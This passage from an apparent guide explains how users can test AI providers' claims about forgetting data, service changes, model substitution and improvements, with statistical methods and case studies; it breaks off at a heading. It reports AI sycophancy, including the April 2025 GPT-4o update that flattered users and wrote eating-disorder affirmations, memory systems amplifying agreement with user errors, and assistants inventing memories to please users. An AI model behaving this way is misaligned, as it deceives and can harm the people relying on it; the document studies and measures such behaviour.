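If the assistant gets none of the five facts right, it may only have stopped mentioning them. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) planted 456 secrets in long conversations, along with ordinary messages that together revealed each secret. For example, a contract names a firm, a filing names its owner, and a dinner booking names the owner's spouse. In the simplest memory system they tested, deleting the messages that stated a secret outright cut correct answers from over 90% to just under 60%. When given the surviving clues, the same models worked out the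 secret at least 96% of the time. Although these clues were planted, real mailboxes contain many similar ones.

Even a fact with no clues around it can leave a trace after it is deleted. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) removed exchanges from a model's conversation memory and found that the model disclosed fewer of the deleted answers than when he told it to forget them. An attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never held the exchange. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which the model gave none of the deleted answers when asked directly, but the scores it assigned to possible answers still revealed that the record had been there. This is a good reason to offer the assistant 20 options instead of asking an open question, although a choice from a list is much less precise than a score.

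Failure to recover any of the planted facts therefore suggests only that the assistant no longer brings them up. The data may still be in backups, datasets set aside for training, or models the provider has already trained. A canary's rank might fall from fourth in the old model to 600th in the next because the provider removed the data, or because training on billions of newer documents weakened its trace.

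## Detecting whether the service changed

Planted facts can show that an assistant received someone's data, but not that the service changed as a result. To check that, a user has to compare enough outputs from before and after the supposed change to rule out chance. This needs no help from the provider, but it works best if the user saved some outputs beforehand.

### Why changes are easy to miss or imagine

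A model usually picks each word partly at random, so it may mention a deadline in one summary of an email and leave it out of the next. Some variation is unintended. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model's probabilities shift slightly depending on which other requests the server is processing and which chips it uses. Someone who compares one old summary with one new one will mostly see this variation.

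Real changes can also reach people unevenly. Providers often release an update to a small share of accounts first, so two friends can disagree about whether the summaries changed and both be right. Some products send easy requests to a cheaper model and hard ones to a stronger model, so a slightly longer email may get a different model. Personal memory also makes results differ between users.

The model's name is little help in detecting a change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers update models, safety policies and servers without changing the name developers use to request the model. Adding a line to the assistant's standing instructions can also alter every summary without a name change.

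Expectations also matter, because a user who has just read "I've improved your email summaries" will look for improvements. When people complained in 2023 that GPT-4 was getting worse, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) thought they were probably noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. He also complained that the lack of release notes made it hard to tell.

### A change test for the email summaries

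A change test is a statistical comparison of an assistant's outputs at two times, or from two accounts. For the invented case, it could go like this:

1. Write 40 invented emails, each containing a deadline, and one fixed request for a summary.
2. Decide what to count. Here it is whether the summary mentions the deadline.
3. Ask for each summary ten times, in a new chat each time, and save all 400 outputs with the date, time, account and settings.
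4. After the claimed change, do the same again with the same emails, request and settings.
5. Mix the two sets and hide the dates before counting, so that expectations can't influence the labels.

The test should run in the app the user uses. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites evidence that the same prompt can get different answers in a real user's ChatGPT or Gemini session than through an API, which developers' software uses to send requests to a model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) explains that chat products can add filters and instructions that developers using the API never encounter.

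Suppose the summary mentions the deadline in 310 of the 400 outputs before the change and 262 of the 400 after it. That is a fall from 77.5% to 65.5%, or 12 percentage points. The simplest test asks how often a gap that large would appear if nothing had changed. The two sets together have a rate of 572/800, or 71.5%, so the standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is:

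√(0.715 × 0.285 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.032

Dividing the gap by the standard error gives z = 0.12/0.032, or about 3.8. If all 800 outputs were independent, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up by chance about once in 6,000 comparisons.

The simple test treats the 800 outputs as independent, but they aren't, because ten summaries of the same email resemble each other. Nearly all ten will mention the deadline if the subject line is "Due Friday", but perhaps two will if the deadline is buried in the fourth paragraph.

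A better test compares each email only with itself. A short program can shuffle the 20 outputs for each of the 40 emails, label ten "before" and ten "after" at random, calculate the overall gap, and repeat this 10,000 times. If only three of the shuffles produce a gap of 12 points or more in either direction, the p-value is about 0.0004. Shuffling within emails removes the differences between easy and hard ones, so the evidence can be stronger than the simple test suggested.

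This shuffle tests whether the summaries of these 40 emails changed, but not whether the change extends to other emails. The loss of 48 mentions could all come from five emails whose summaries almost stopped mentioning the deadline, while the other 35 stayed the same. To test for a general change, the program should swap the labels for all ten outputs of an email together. If only five emails changed, they would all change in the same direction by chance 2 times in 32, or 6%, which is weak evidence about the user's inbox as a whole. The evidence would be much stronger if most of the 40 emails had each lost one or two mentions.

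Collecting 400 outputs by hand takes nearly seven hours at a minute each. A user might prefer ten emails with five summaries each, but the same 12-point fall would then give a z of only 1.3, which could easily be due to chance. A test that small can reliably detect only changes of around 25 points or more. Testing a single feature also helps, because checking 20 unrelated ones at the usual 5% threshold gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

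### Measuring false alarms

A p-value can be wrong if the outputs vary in ways the test doesn't allow for. For example, ten summaries collected within a minute may all come from the same overloaded server. The remedy is to collect two full sets on the same day and compare them as if one were "before" and the other "after". A later fall of 12 points stands out if these two sets differ by only one or two points, but not if they differ by ten.

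One same-day comparison is not enough to estimate how often the test gives false alarms. A user who repeats it 20 times with a 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm, and many more would mean that the test is too sensitive.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) used two runs a day to study how chatbots' ratings drifted in the weeks before the US midterm elections. For most of the chatbots, the average difference in the ratings of presidential actions grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points in the 24 days after the first day. For Mistral, which changed its system during the study, the difference reached 1.0. The study used a new question order each day but the same order for both runs within a day, so the reordering may explain part of the difference between days, which is a good reason to keep everything except the date the same.

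The time of day may also matter. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) found that one fixed version of GPT-4o, given the same physics task repeatedly, varied in accuracy with the hour and the weekday. The study covered only one model and one task, but running both halves of a change test at the same times on the same weekdays takes no extra effort.

### Without a saved baseline

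Most people only think of testing after they see the claim, but they can still test for a change that comes from memory by switching memory off. If the summaries are the same with memory on and off, stored notes probably aren't affecting them much. If they differ, the assistant is personalising them, although the test doesn't show when that started.

Old chats can also serve as a baseline. Suppose the user finds 20 emails that they pasted in before the claim, each with its original summary. They ask for ten new summaries of each email and check whether the original is the longest of the 11. If nothing has changed, each original has a 1 in 11 chance of being the longest, and six or more of the 20 would be the longest only about 0.7% of the time. The user should include every email from the chosen period, since the summaries people remember tend to be unusually good or bad, but leave out chats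 in which they asked for something shorter.

The user can also compare their account with a new one that has no memory or connected apps. This can't show what the service was like last month, but it can show whether the service now treats the user's account differently. With a baseline from both accounts, the user can also compare how much each one changed. If mentions of the deadline fall by 12 points on the user's account and 11 on the new one, the provider probably changed something for everyone, and the user's messages are an unlikely cause.

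Developers can sometimes request older, dated versions of a model through the API and compare them directly with the current one. Otherwise, the best option is to save some of the current responses as a baseline for checking the next claim.

### The ChatGPT drift study of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares dated versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, from March and June 2023. When the models were asked whether a number was prime and told to think step by step, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

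Those figures come from a revised version of the study. The first version used only prime numbers, as TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023) explains, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers that weren't prime, and the decline disappeared. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), they argued that the study had confused behaviour with capability, since a model may be able to do something and still not do it when given a particular prompt. They found that users now needed slightly different prompts, but they found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any ability.

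The revised test has equal numbers of primes and non-primes, so a model can't score 84% by always giving the same answer. This weakens the part of their objection that suggested both versions were guessing. The June version, however, called 98.7% of the numbers non-prime. It had also stopped writing out its steps, and its average response shrank from 638 characters to four. This supports their main point, because a model that skips the steps may still be able to do them.

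The large change in behaviour is undisputed. On a second maths task, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that in the study's repeat tests, the same version's answers differed only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

If the email summaries start omitting deadlines, the user could add "include any deadlines" to the request. If the deadlines come back, the assistant can still find them but no longer includes them unless asked, which may or may not be an improvement.

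### Model equality testing

Counting one feature of the outputs misses changes in other features. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a test that compares whole outputs, so nobody has to choose which features to check in advance.

The test compares two outputs position by position and counts how many positions match. Suppose outputs of 50 tokens match in 12 positions on average when both come from the "before" set, in 12 when both come from the "after" set, and in only nine when one comes from each. The test adds the two averages within the sets and subtracts twice the average between them:

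12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6

If both sets came from the same model under the same settings, the statistic should be close to zero. Shuffling the labels within each prompt shows how large it can get by chance. The statistic is a version of the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

The researchers tried the test on models they had altered themselves. Some were quantized, meaning their internal numbers were stored less precisely to reduce computing costs, and others were watermarked with a hidden statistical pattern in their text. With about ten samples for each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected these changes about three times in four. It was much worse at detecting the mildest reduction in precision. It nearly always detected a swap between unrelated models, but it detected only about three-quarters of swaps between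 closely related models in Meta's Llama family.

In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one company) for four Llama models. Meta publishes these models, so the researchers could run the originals for comparison. Eleven of the 31 endpoints gave outputs detectably different from the originals'. The test should wrongly flag about 1% of endpoints that serve the original model, so on average it would flag fewer than one of the 31 by mistake. Each audit cost under a dollar.

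Several endpoints belonged to the same company, and a difference can come from a software error or an undisclosed setting, so the result doesn't show that 11 companies cheated. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and says he did the work at Stanford and didn't share the results with the company before publication.

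A user of a chat app can't run the original model but can compare the app's current outputs with its earlier ones. This comparison can show that something changed, but not what changed.

### When the model isn't the one advertised

A provider might save money by quietly answering some requests with a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how well outsiders can detect this practice, which it calls model substitution.

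Asking the model what it is doesn't work. In tests, models could often name their family and developer, but they gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. They also often claimed to be Meta's Llama when an instruction told them they were. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than chance at telling a quantized model from the original.

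A dishonest provider can also interfere with the test by using the cheaper model for only a fraction of requests, which makes the difference harder to detect, or by recognising well-known test questions and sending those to the real model. This is another reason for users to write their own emails instead of copying prompts from a published benchmark. Cai and colleagues think hardware that can prove which model a server runs would be a more dependable solution, if providers adopt it.

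An honest provider's choices can make it look as if the provider has substituted a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers choose their own randomness settings and default instructions, usually without documenting them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tries to distinguish such choices from substitution. Its audit flagged a small change in randomness 8% of the time and a different model 78% of the time. But it also flagged the same model 61% of the time when only the amount of reasoning before each answer had changed. A user would care about that change, though it isn't the fraud the audit was designed to find.

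The clearest evidence that services misstate which model they provide comes from resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service isn't available. Researchers had used them in 187 academic papers.

Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints from three of these services by fingerprinting, which means sending chosen questions to an endpoint and finding the known model whose answers are most similar. For 11 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

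Some of the other mismatches are less suspicious. An endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini most resembled GPT-5, a substitution unlikely to save money, and one sold as DeepSeek-Chat matched another DeepSeek version. In a trial with known models, the fingerprinting method wrongly flagged 3% of cases with no substitution and missed 5% of substitutions. In the same trial, model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%.

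A service can also perform badly even when its fingerprint matches the right model. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched, but they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The researchers couldn't establish why. People who use an assistant from a small company that resells a larger company's model have more reason to worry about this than those who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly.

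### Detecting a change with one letter

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text. These contain far more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues built a monitor that sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the logarithms of these probabilities. It repeats the request, averages each token's log probability, and uses a shuffle test to check whether the averages have changed.

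In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single small step of extra training. Using it to check an endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They set a high threshold, so they may have missed small changes. They asked four providers about some of the earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. So nobody has confirmed what any of the 37 were. At least one was probably cosmetic, because the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The monitor found no changes in 19 OpenAI endpoints.

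Only 23% of the endpoints that researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many providers, returned token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It finds prompts where two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model visibly alters how often each appears. This makes monitoring about 30 times cheaper than earlier methods.

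The same idea can improve the email test. An email whose deadline appears in about half the summaries is more likely to reveal a small change than one whose deadline always appears. The user can find such emails in a short trial before collecting the baseline.

Most users can't run these monitors themselves. Customers of hosted services typically see only a fixed interface and can't control how the model samples its answers, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026).

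### Who notices first

A provider knows what it changed and when, so its changelog ought to be better evidence than any outside test, but the provider may not know what effect the change had. Anthropic has published two unusually detailed accounts of quality faults in Claude, and in both cases users complained before the company had found the cause.

On 5 August 2025, a fault began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began reporting problems in early August, but the company couldn't tell these reports from the usual complaints and didn't open an investigation until late August. By then two more faults had appeared. Anthropic's tests had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations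 that had gone wrong.

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, or about three outputs in a 400-output test, too few for any user to detect. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. It affected some users much more than others because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same faulty server. By 9 September, Willison (2025) had quoted a notice on Anthropic's status page that acknowledged the fault and said it began on 5 August.

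The following spring brought six weeks of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes as wildly varied. Fortune covered the backlash on 14 April (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*), nine days before the company explained it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blamed three changes to the product. The table lists them after the server fault of August 2025:

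| Change | Began | Anthropic fixed or reversed it | Days from start to full public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | 43 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 50 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 28 |
| Instruction to write shorter replies | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 7 |

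When Anthropic reduced Claude's reasoning, it announced the change in the app, so anyone who read the release notes would have known about it. Its tests had suggested that Claude would be only slightly less capable, but many users disagreed. The instruction to write shorter replies had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only broader tests during the investigation showed a 3% drop in one evaluation.

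Monitoring Anthropic's API would have caught none of the 2026 changes, because they affected only products built on it. A change test inside Claude Code might have caught them. *Silent Updates* (2026) raises a similar concern about official documents, since a published evaluation may describe a different system from the one people now use.

These cases show that a provider can sincerely report no problem while its users are experiencing one. They don't show that complaints are usually right, because a company has little reason to publish a long report about a fault that turned out not to exist. Anthropic says it was able to find the 2026 faults because people sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. A user who has run the same prompts on two dates and saved the outputs can send the provider examples of this kind.

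## Measuring whether the change was an improvement

Checking a claim of improvement starts with choosing what to measure, and that choice depends on what the service is for. A change test can show that an assistant's email summaries mention deadlines less often than they did last month, but someone who only wants to know which emails to open may prefer the new summaries.

### One change, five measures

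Suppose the provider in the invented case makes the summaries shorter and friendlier. Apart from the deadline rates, which come from the change test, the figures here are new inventions:

| Measure | Before | After | The summaries seem to have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success: the summary mentions the deadline | 77.5% | 65.5% | got worse |
| Time to read a summary | 30 seconds | 20 seconds | got better |
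| Time to read it and find any missing deadline | 50 seconds | 51 seconds | stayed about the same |
| Average user rating, out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.2 | got better |
| Messages the user sends per day | 12 | 15 | got better, if the provider's goal is more use |

The third row assumes that finding a missing deadline takes 90 seconds. The user reads faster but has to look up the deadline for 12 more emails in every 100, which cancels out the time saved.

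People who can't find a deadline in an email summary may send extra messages to ask for it. A provider that judges the summaries by engagement, meaning how much people use the product, would count those messages as a success. Retention, the share of customers who stay, has a similar weakness. Someone may stay because the assistant holds two years of notes about them, even if it summarises their email badly.

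Ratings are unreliable because a reader can't see what a summary leaves out. PsyPost's *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds* describes an experiment in which an algorithm hid much of the material people were learning. They still felt sure of their answers when tested on categories they hadn't seen. The task was artificial, but someone who reads only the summary of an email is in a similar position.

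For email summaries, a good measure is whether the user can tell from the summary alone what the sender wants and by when. Counting omissions separately from invented details helps, since longer summaries may leave out less but contain more errors of invention. The user should choose the measure before looking at any results, as with the change test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update had done well on the company's main measures, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

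According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. In one stage of training, software scores the model's responses using several "reward signals", and the training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. One of the changes added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

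Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version. The company looks at their ratings, their choices between side-by-side replies and how they use the product. These users seemed to like the update.

Some of the expert testers who try each new model by hand said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while, yet none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The company gave the favourable numbers more weight than a few testers' unease.

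OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. It later said the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In one example that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites from Bloomberg, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

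In the longer account, published on 2 May, OpenAI suggests that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs ratings probably added to the problem, since people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company called this an early assessment. Neither account includes the A/B results, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update.

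Suppose ChatGPT had displayed the notice "We've improved ChatGPT by learning from your feedback" with the update. The model had changed, and users' data had helped to change it. OpenAI could even have supported the word "improved" with its own measurements, but the claim of improvement would still have been wrong. OpenAI didn't actually announce the update proactively, because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good.

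### Why feeling an improvement is weak evidence

Someone looking for a promised improvement is in much the same position as a volunteer in a placebo experiment where researchers tell people that a system has a helpful feature when it doesn't, then compare what people report with how well they perform.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues asked people to unscramble words in two rounds. They told participants that in one round an AI would watch them through the webcam and adjust the difficulty to their stress. There was no AI, and the puzzles were equally hard in both rounds.

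In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) had people identify letters that flashed on a screen, with a fake AI supposedly switched on or off. They told one group that the AI improved performance and the other that it made performance worse and increased stress. Both groups expected to do better with the AI.

*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse. The researchers described it as a plain mouse in one round, assisted by predictive AI in another, and guided by a body sensor in a third.

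In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered people two chatbots, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. Both were the same model, GPT-4o mini. Of the 173 participants who also saw that the three-star chatbot had a better energy rating, 68 chose it.

The table gives effect sizes as r or d, two scales for the size of a difference. By the usual convention, an r of 0.1 is small and an r of 0.5 is large, while a d of 0.2 is small and a d of 0.5 is medium.

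| Experiment | What people expected or felt | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment, 75 people analysed | Rated their own performance higher after the "AI" round (r = 0.45) | Solved 61.2% of puzzles with the "AI" and 60.8% without (d = −0.02) |
| Kloft and colleagues, 64 people | Estimated 142 correct answers out of 200 with the "AI" and 130 without (d = 0.53) | Reacted in 604 milliseconds with it and 611 without (d = 0.12) |
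| von Felten and colleagues, 28 people | Expected to do better with the "AI" mouse (r about 0.5), but later ratings of usability and effort showed no clear difference | No significant difference in speed or accuracy |
| Klesel and Messer, 173 people | Those who chose the three-star chatbot were less satisfied (r = 0.26) and rated its quality lower (r = 0.27) | Sent about as many prompts, of similar length |

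The chatbot result is the hardest to interpret because people chose their own label. Those who gave up two stars to save energy may already have been less enthusiastic about chatbots.

The mouse study is evidence against a strong placebo effect, since people's higher expectations did not carry over into the later questionnaires. In interviews, though, people called the "AI" mouse "smoother" and "faster", and nobody suspected a trick. In an earlier experiment by Kosch and colleagues, only one of two descriptions of an AI raised people's ratings of their own performance afterwards, and the effect was smaller (r = 0.17). So a label doesn't always make people feel an improvement, but it does so often enough that users can't rely on that feeling to confirm that a service improved.

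Calling something personal can have a similar effect. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) recounts that psychologists have known since 1949 that people rate a description of themselves more favourably when they believe somebody wrote it for them, even if everyone gets the same text. In *Personalised Recommendations in Mental Health Apps* (2021), the experiment closest to the invented case, researchers asked users for access to their data so that the app could personalise its recommendations, then ignored the data and recommended popular activities at random. Users still perceived the recommendations as personalised.

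People also get better with practice. In the letter task, participants reacted 23 milliseconds faster in the second half than in the first, about three times the difference the fake AI made. A user who has spent six months learning how to ask for summaries may credit the assistant with their own improvement.

Expectations can lower ratings too. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with the same sycophantic chatbot, some of them beneath a banner warning about its effects on users. The warning slightly lowered their ratings of the chatbot's responses (d = −0.14). Someone who has just discovered that a provider took their messages may judge the new summaries harshly for reasons unrelated to the summaries.

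### A blind paired test

In a blind paired test, the user compares old and new summaries with the dates hidden, as in the change test, but judges which is more useful instead of counting one feature. The user needs summaries of the same emails from before and after the change, then does the following:

1. Ask a friend, or write a short program, to put each pair side by side in random order, without dates, and keep the key.
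2. Read the original email first, since an omission is hard to notice otherwise.
3. Pick the summary that would have been more useful. If neither would, record a tie.
4. After judging each pair, guess which summary is new.
5. Look at the key only after judging every pair.

The guesses in step 4 show whether the test was blind. If the new summaries are all half as long, the user will recognise them, and their preference may again reflect what they expect of the new version.

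Suppose the user judges 40 pairs, with no ties, and prefers the new summary in 26. If the two versions were equally good, each choice would be like a coin toss, and the chance of the new version winning 26 or more times would be about 0.04. The old version would be just as likely to win that often by luck, so the two-sided p-value, which covers both possibilities, is about 0.08.

The new version's 26 wins out of 40 are inconclusive by the usual 5% standard, so the claim remains unresolved. The results are compatible both with no preference and with a preference for the new version nearly 80% of the time. One more win would have brought the p-value just below 0.04, which is a good reason not to treat 5% as a sharp line between a real preference and chance.

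The test was too small from the start. Even if the user truly prefers the new summaries 65% of the time, a 40-pair test would detect it less than half the time. The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detection depends on how strong the preference is:

| True preference for one version | Pairs needed, approximately |
|---|---|
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 195 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 75% | 29 |

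A user who gets 26 out of 40 and keeps adding pairs until the p-value drops below 0.05 has many chances to get a positive result by luck. It is better to plan for 85 pairs, or to treat the first 40 as a trial and run a new test.

Judging 85 pairs is tedious, and a second AI model could do some of it. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025), a model's ratings of creative work correlated with people's at 0.72, which is good but far from perfect. Models also need blinding. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that in one comparison, text by Claude scored 60% when labeled as Claude's and about 18% when labeled as Gemini's.

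Blinding prevents the assistant's claim of improvement from influencing the user's preference, but a user who doesn't know which summary is new can still prefer the one that calls their idea brilliant. The user should therefore also count omissions and errors in the same summaries.

### Separating your data from a general upgrade

Even a clear win for the new summaries could come from an upgrade for everyone. As with the change test, comparing two accounts helps, this time one with data use on and one with it off. Here, success means that a summary includes everything the user needs, and the figures are again invented:

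| Account | Success before | Success after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data use on | 60% | 72% | 12 points |
| Data use off | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

The account with data use on improved by 12 points, and the account with data use off improved by 10. The first account would probably have gained about 10 points without the user's data, so the data accounts for the remaining 2. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that nothing else differed between the accounts, which would be false if, for example, the provider had released the upgrade to one account before the other.

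A 2-point contribution is also too small for one person to measure. With 400 summaries in each of the four groups, the margin of error would be about 9 points either way, so the true contribution could be anywhere from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 11. Detecting a 2-point effect with 80% probability would take about 17,500 summaries per group. A large provider could collect that many in a day by switching data use off for a random selection of accounts. Comparing people who opted out with people who didn't would be less convincing, because the two groups may use the assistant differently.

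The result also depends on which setting is turned off. Turning memory off shows how much the stored notes help. The same test with the training setting shows almost nothing, because the account still uses the shared model, which the provider has trained on everyone else's data and perhaps on this user's older chats. Some of the 10-point general gain may come from other people's messages.

The user could also set up a third account and give it invented notes about a stranger. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, makes a similar comparison by testing models with no user profile, with the right profile, and with the profile of someone as different from the user as possible. If the stranger's notes improve the summaries as much as the user's own, the benefit comes from having extra instructions, and the user's personal data wasn't needed.

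Without a suitable comparison group, it is easy to overestimate the effect of personalisation. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received personalised responses from a chatbot shifted their beliefs towards the truth by 0.35 points on average, compared with 0.1 in the control group, and were more likely to say they felt better informed. But the researchers attribute the larger shift to the bot's presence, and a bot that gave everyone the same accurate answers might have worked just as well.

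### What personalisation does to quality

Recent experiments don't show that personalisation reliably makes answers better. They mostly cover advice, arguments and persuasion, where an assistant has more opportunity to flatter than in an email summary.

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models on five sets of questions. When a model gave advice, information about the user made it more likely to challenge the user's assumptions. When it acted as a social peer in a debate, the same kind of information made it abandon its position more often. Personalised models also generally offered more emotional validation and hedged more, so their advice could feel kinder without being any better.

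Memory can make models more likely to agree with a user's mistakes. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, then tested whether it affected later answers. The paper compared three memory systems with models that received the old conversations in full. The memory systems produced more sycophancy, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from the chats. A likely reason is that a note such as "believes the invoice is due in March" preserves the error but omits the assistant's correction. One remedy the paper proposes is to include the assistant's side of the conversation in the memory.

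User data doesn't make every model more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement with users, but the profiles had no such effect on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model builds them poorly. Information about the user didn't make GPT-5.1 more sycophantic either.

Personal information can also be wrong or out of date. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals that were generic, tailored to the reader's demographic group, or tailored to the wrong group. Correctly tailored appeals raised more than generic ones in one of two studies. Appeals tailored to the wrong group did worst in both. An assistant that has saved a friend's preferences as the user's could likewise do worse than one with no memory.

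An increase in donations helps the charity but doesn't necessarily help the people who give. The same problem arises when an assistant uses personal details to recommend something. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people ranked similar stocks and then heard an AI argue for one that the researchers had assigned to it. When the AI related its argument to a person's circumstances, people moved further towards its choice, although it gave them no new evidence. They did not rate its answers as better or more trustworthy. Personalisation can therefore change people's decisions without making the answers seem better to them, and a provider that counted accepted recommendations would record that change as an improvement.

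Telling people about sycophancy doesn't seem to protect them much. The warning banners lowered people's opinion of the sycophantic chatbot but had little effect on how far they followed its advice.

A user can add a check for flattery to the on-and-off comparison by including 20 requests that contain a mistake, such as "Summarise this email about Thursday's meeting" when the email says Tuesday, and counting how often each account corrects it. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, suggests another check, which is to ask about something the user never told the assistant. If the user asks, "Do you remember that I don't care about deadlines?" and the assistant agrees, it has invented a memory to please them, and may start leaving deadlines out.

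## Comparing the assistant's account with the operator's logs

A user can catch an assistant agreeing with an invented memory, but its replies don't show whether the software behind its real memories works. The evidence for that is in the logs and source code held by the operator. The operator is whoever runs the assistant, usually the provider but sometimes a research team testing its own system.

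### Auditing one claim at a time

Ikeda and Ishikawa describe an audit for assistants with memory. It needs the assistant's statements about itself, users' opinions of those statements, a log of everything the software wrote to memory, and the source code. The auditor then works through these steps:

1. Turn each statement into a claim that evidence could support or contradict.
2. Identify the mechanism the claim depends on and the records it would leave if it ran.
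3. Look for the mechanism in the code and logs, and compare the result with what users believe.
4. If the mechanism never ran, optionally put the old log entries through a repaired version to estimate what it would have done.
5. Return a verdict of supported, contradicted or unresolved, with the reason.

In the invented case, "learning from your messages" might depend on three pieces of software. One reads the messages, another writes a note about them, and a third adds the note to the model's input when the user asks for a summary. An auditor would look for all three in the code, then for log entries showing that each ran on this account before the summaries changed. If the log shows that the software saved a note but never used it, the messages can't have improved the summaries that way.

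The second step takes judgement, because an auditor who considers only stored notes could overlook emails the user pasted into the same conversation and wrongly conclude that the assistant learned nothing from them.

### The Lita study

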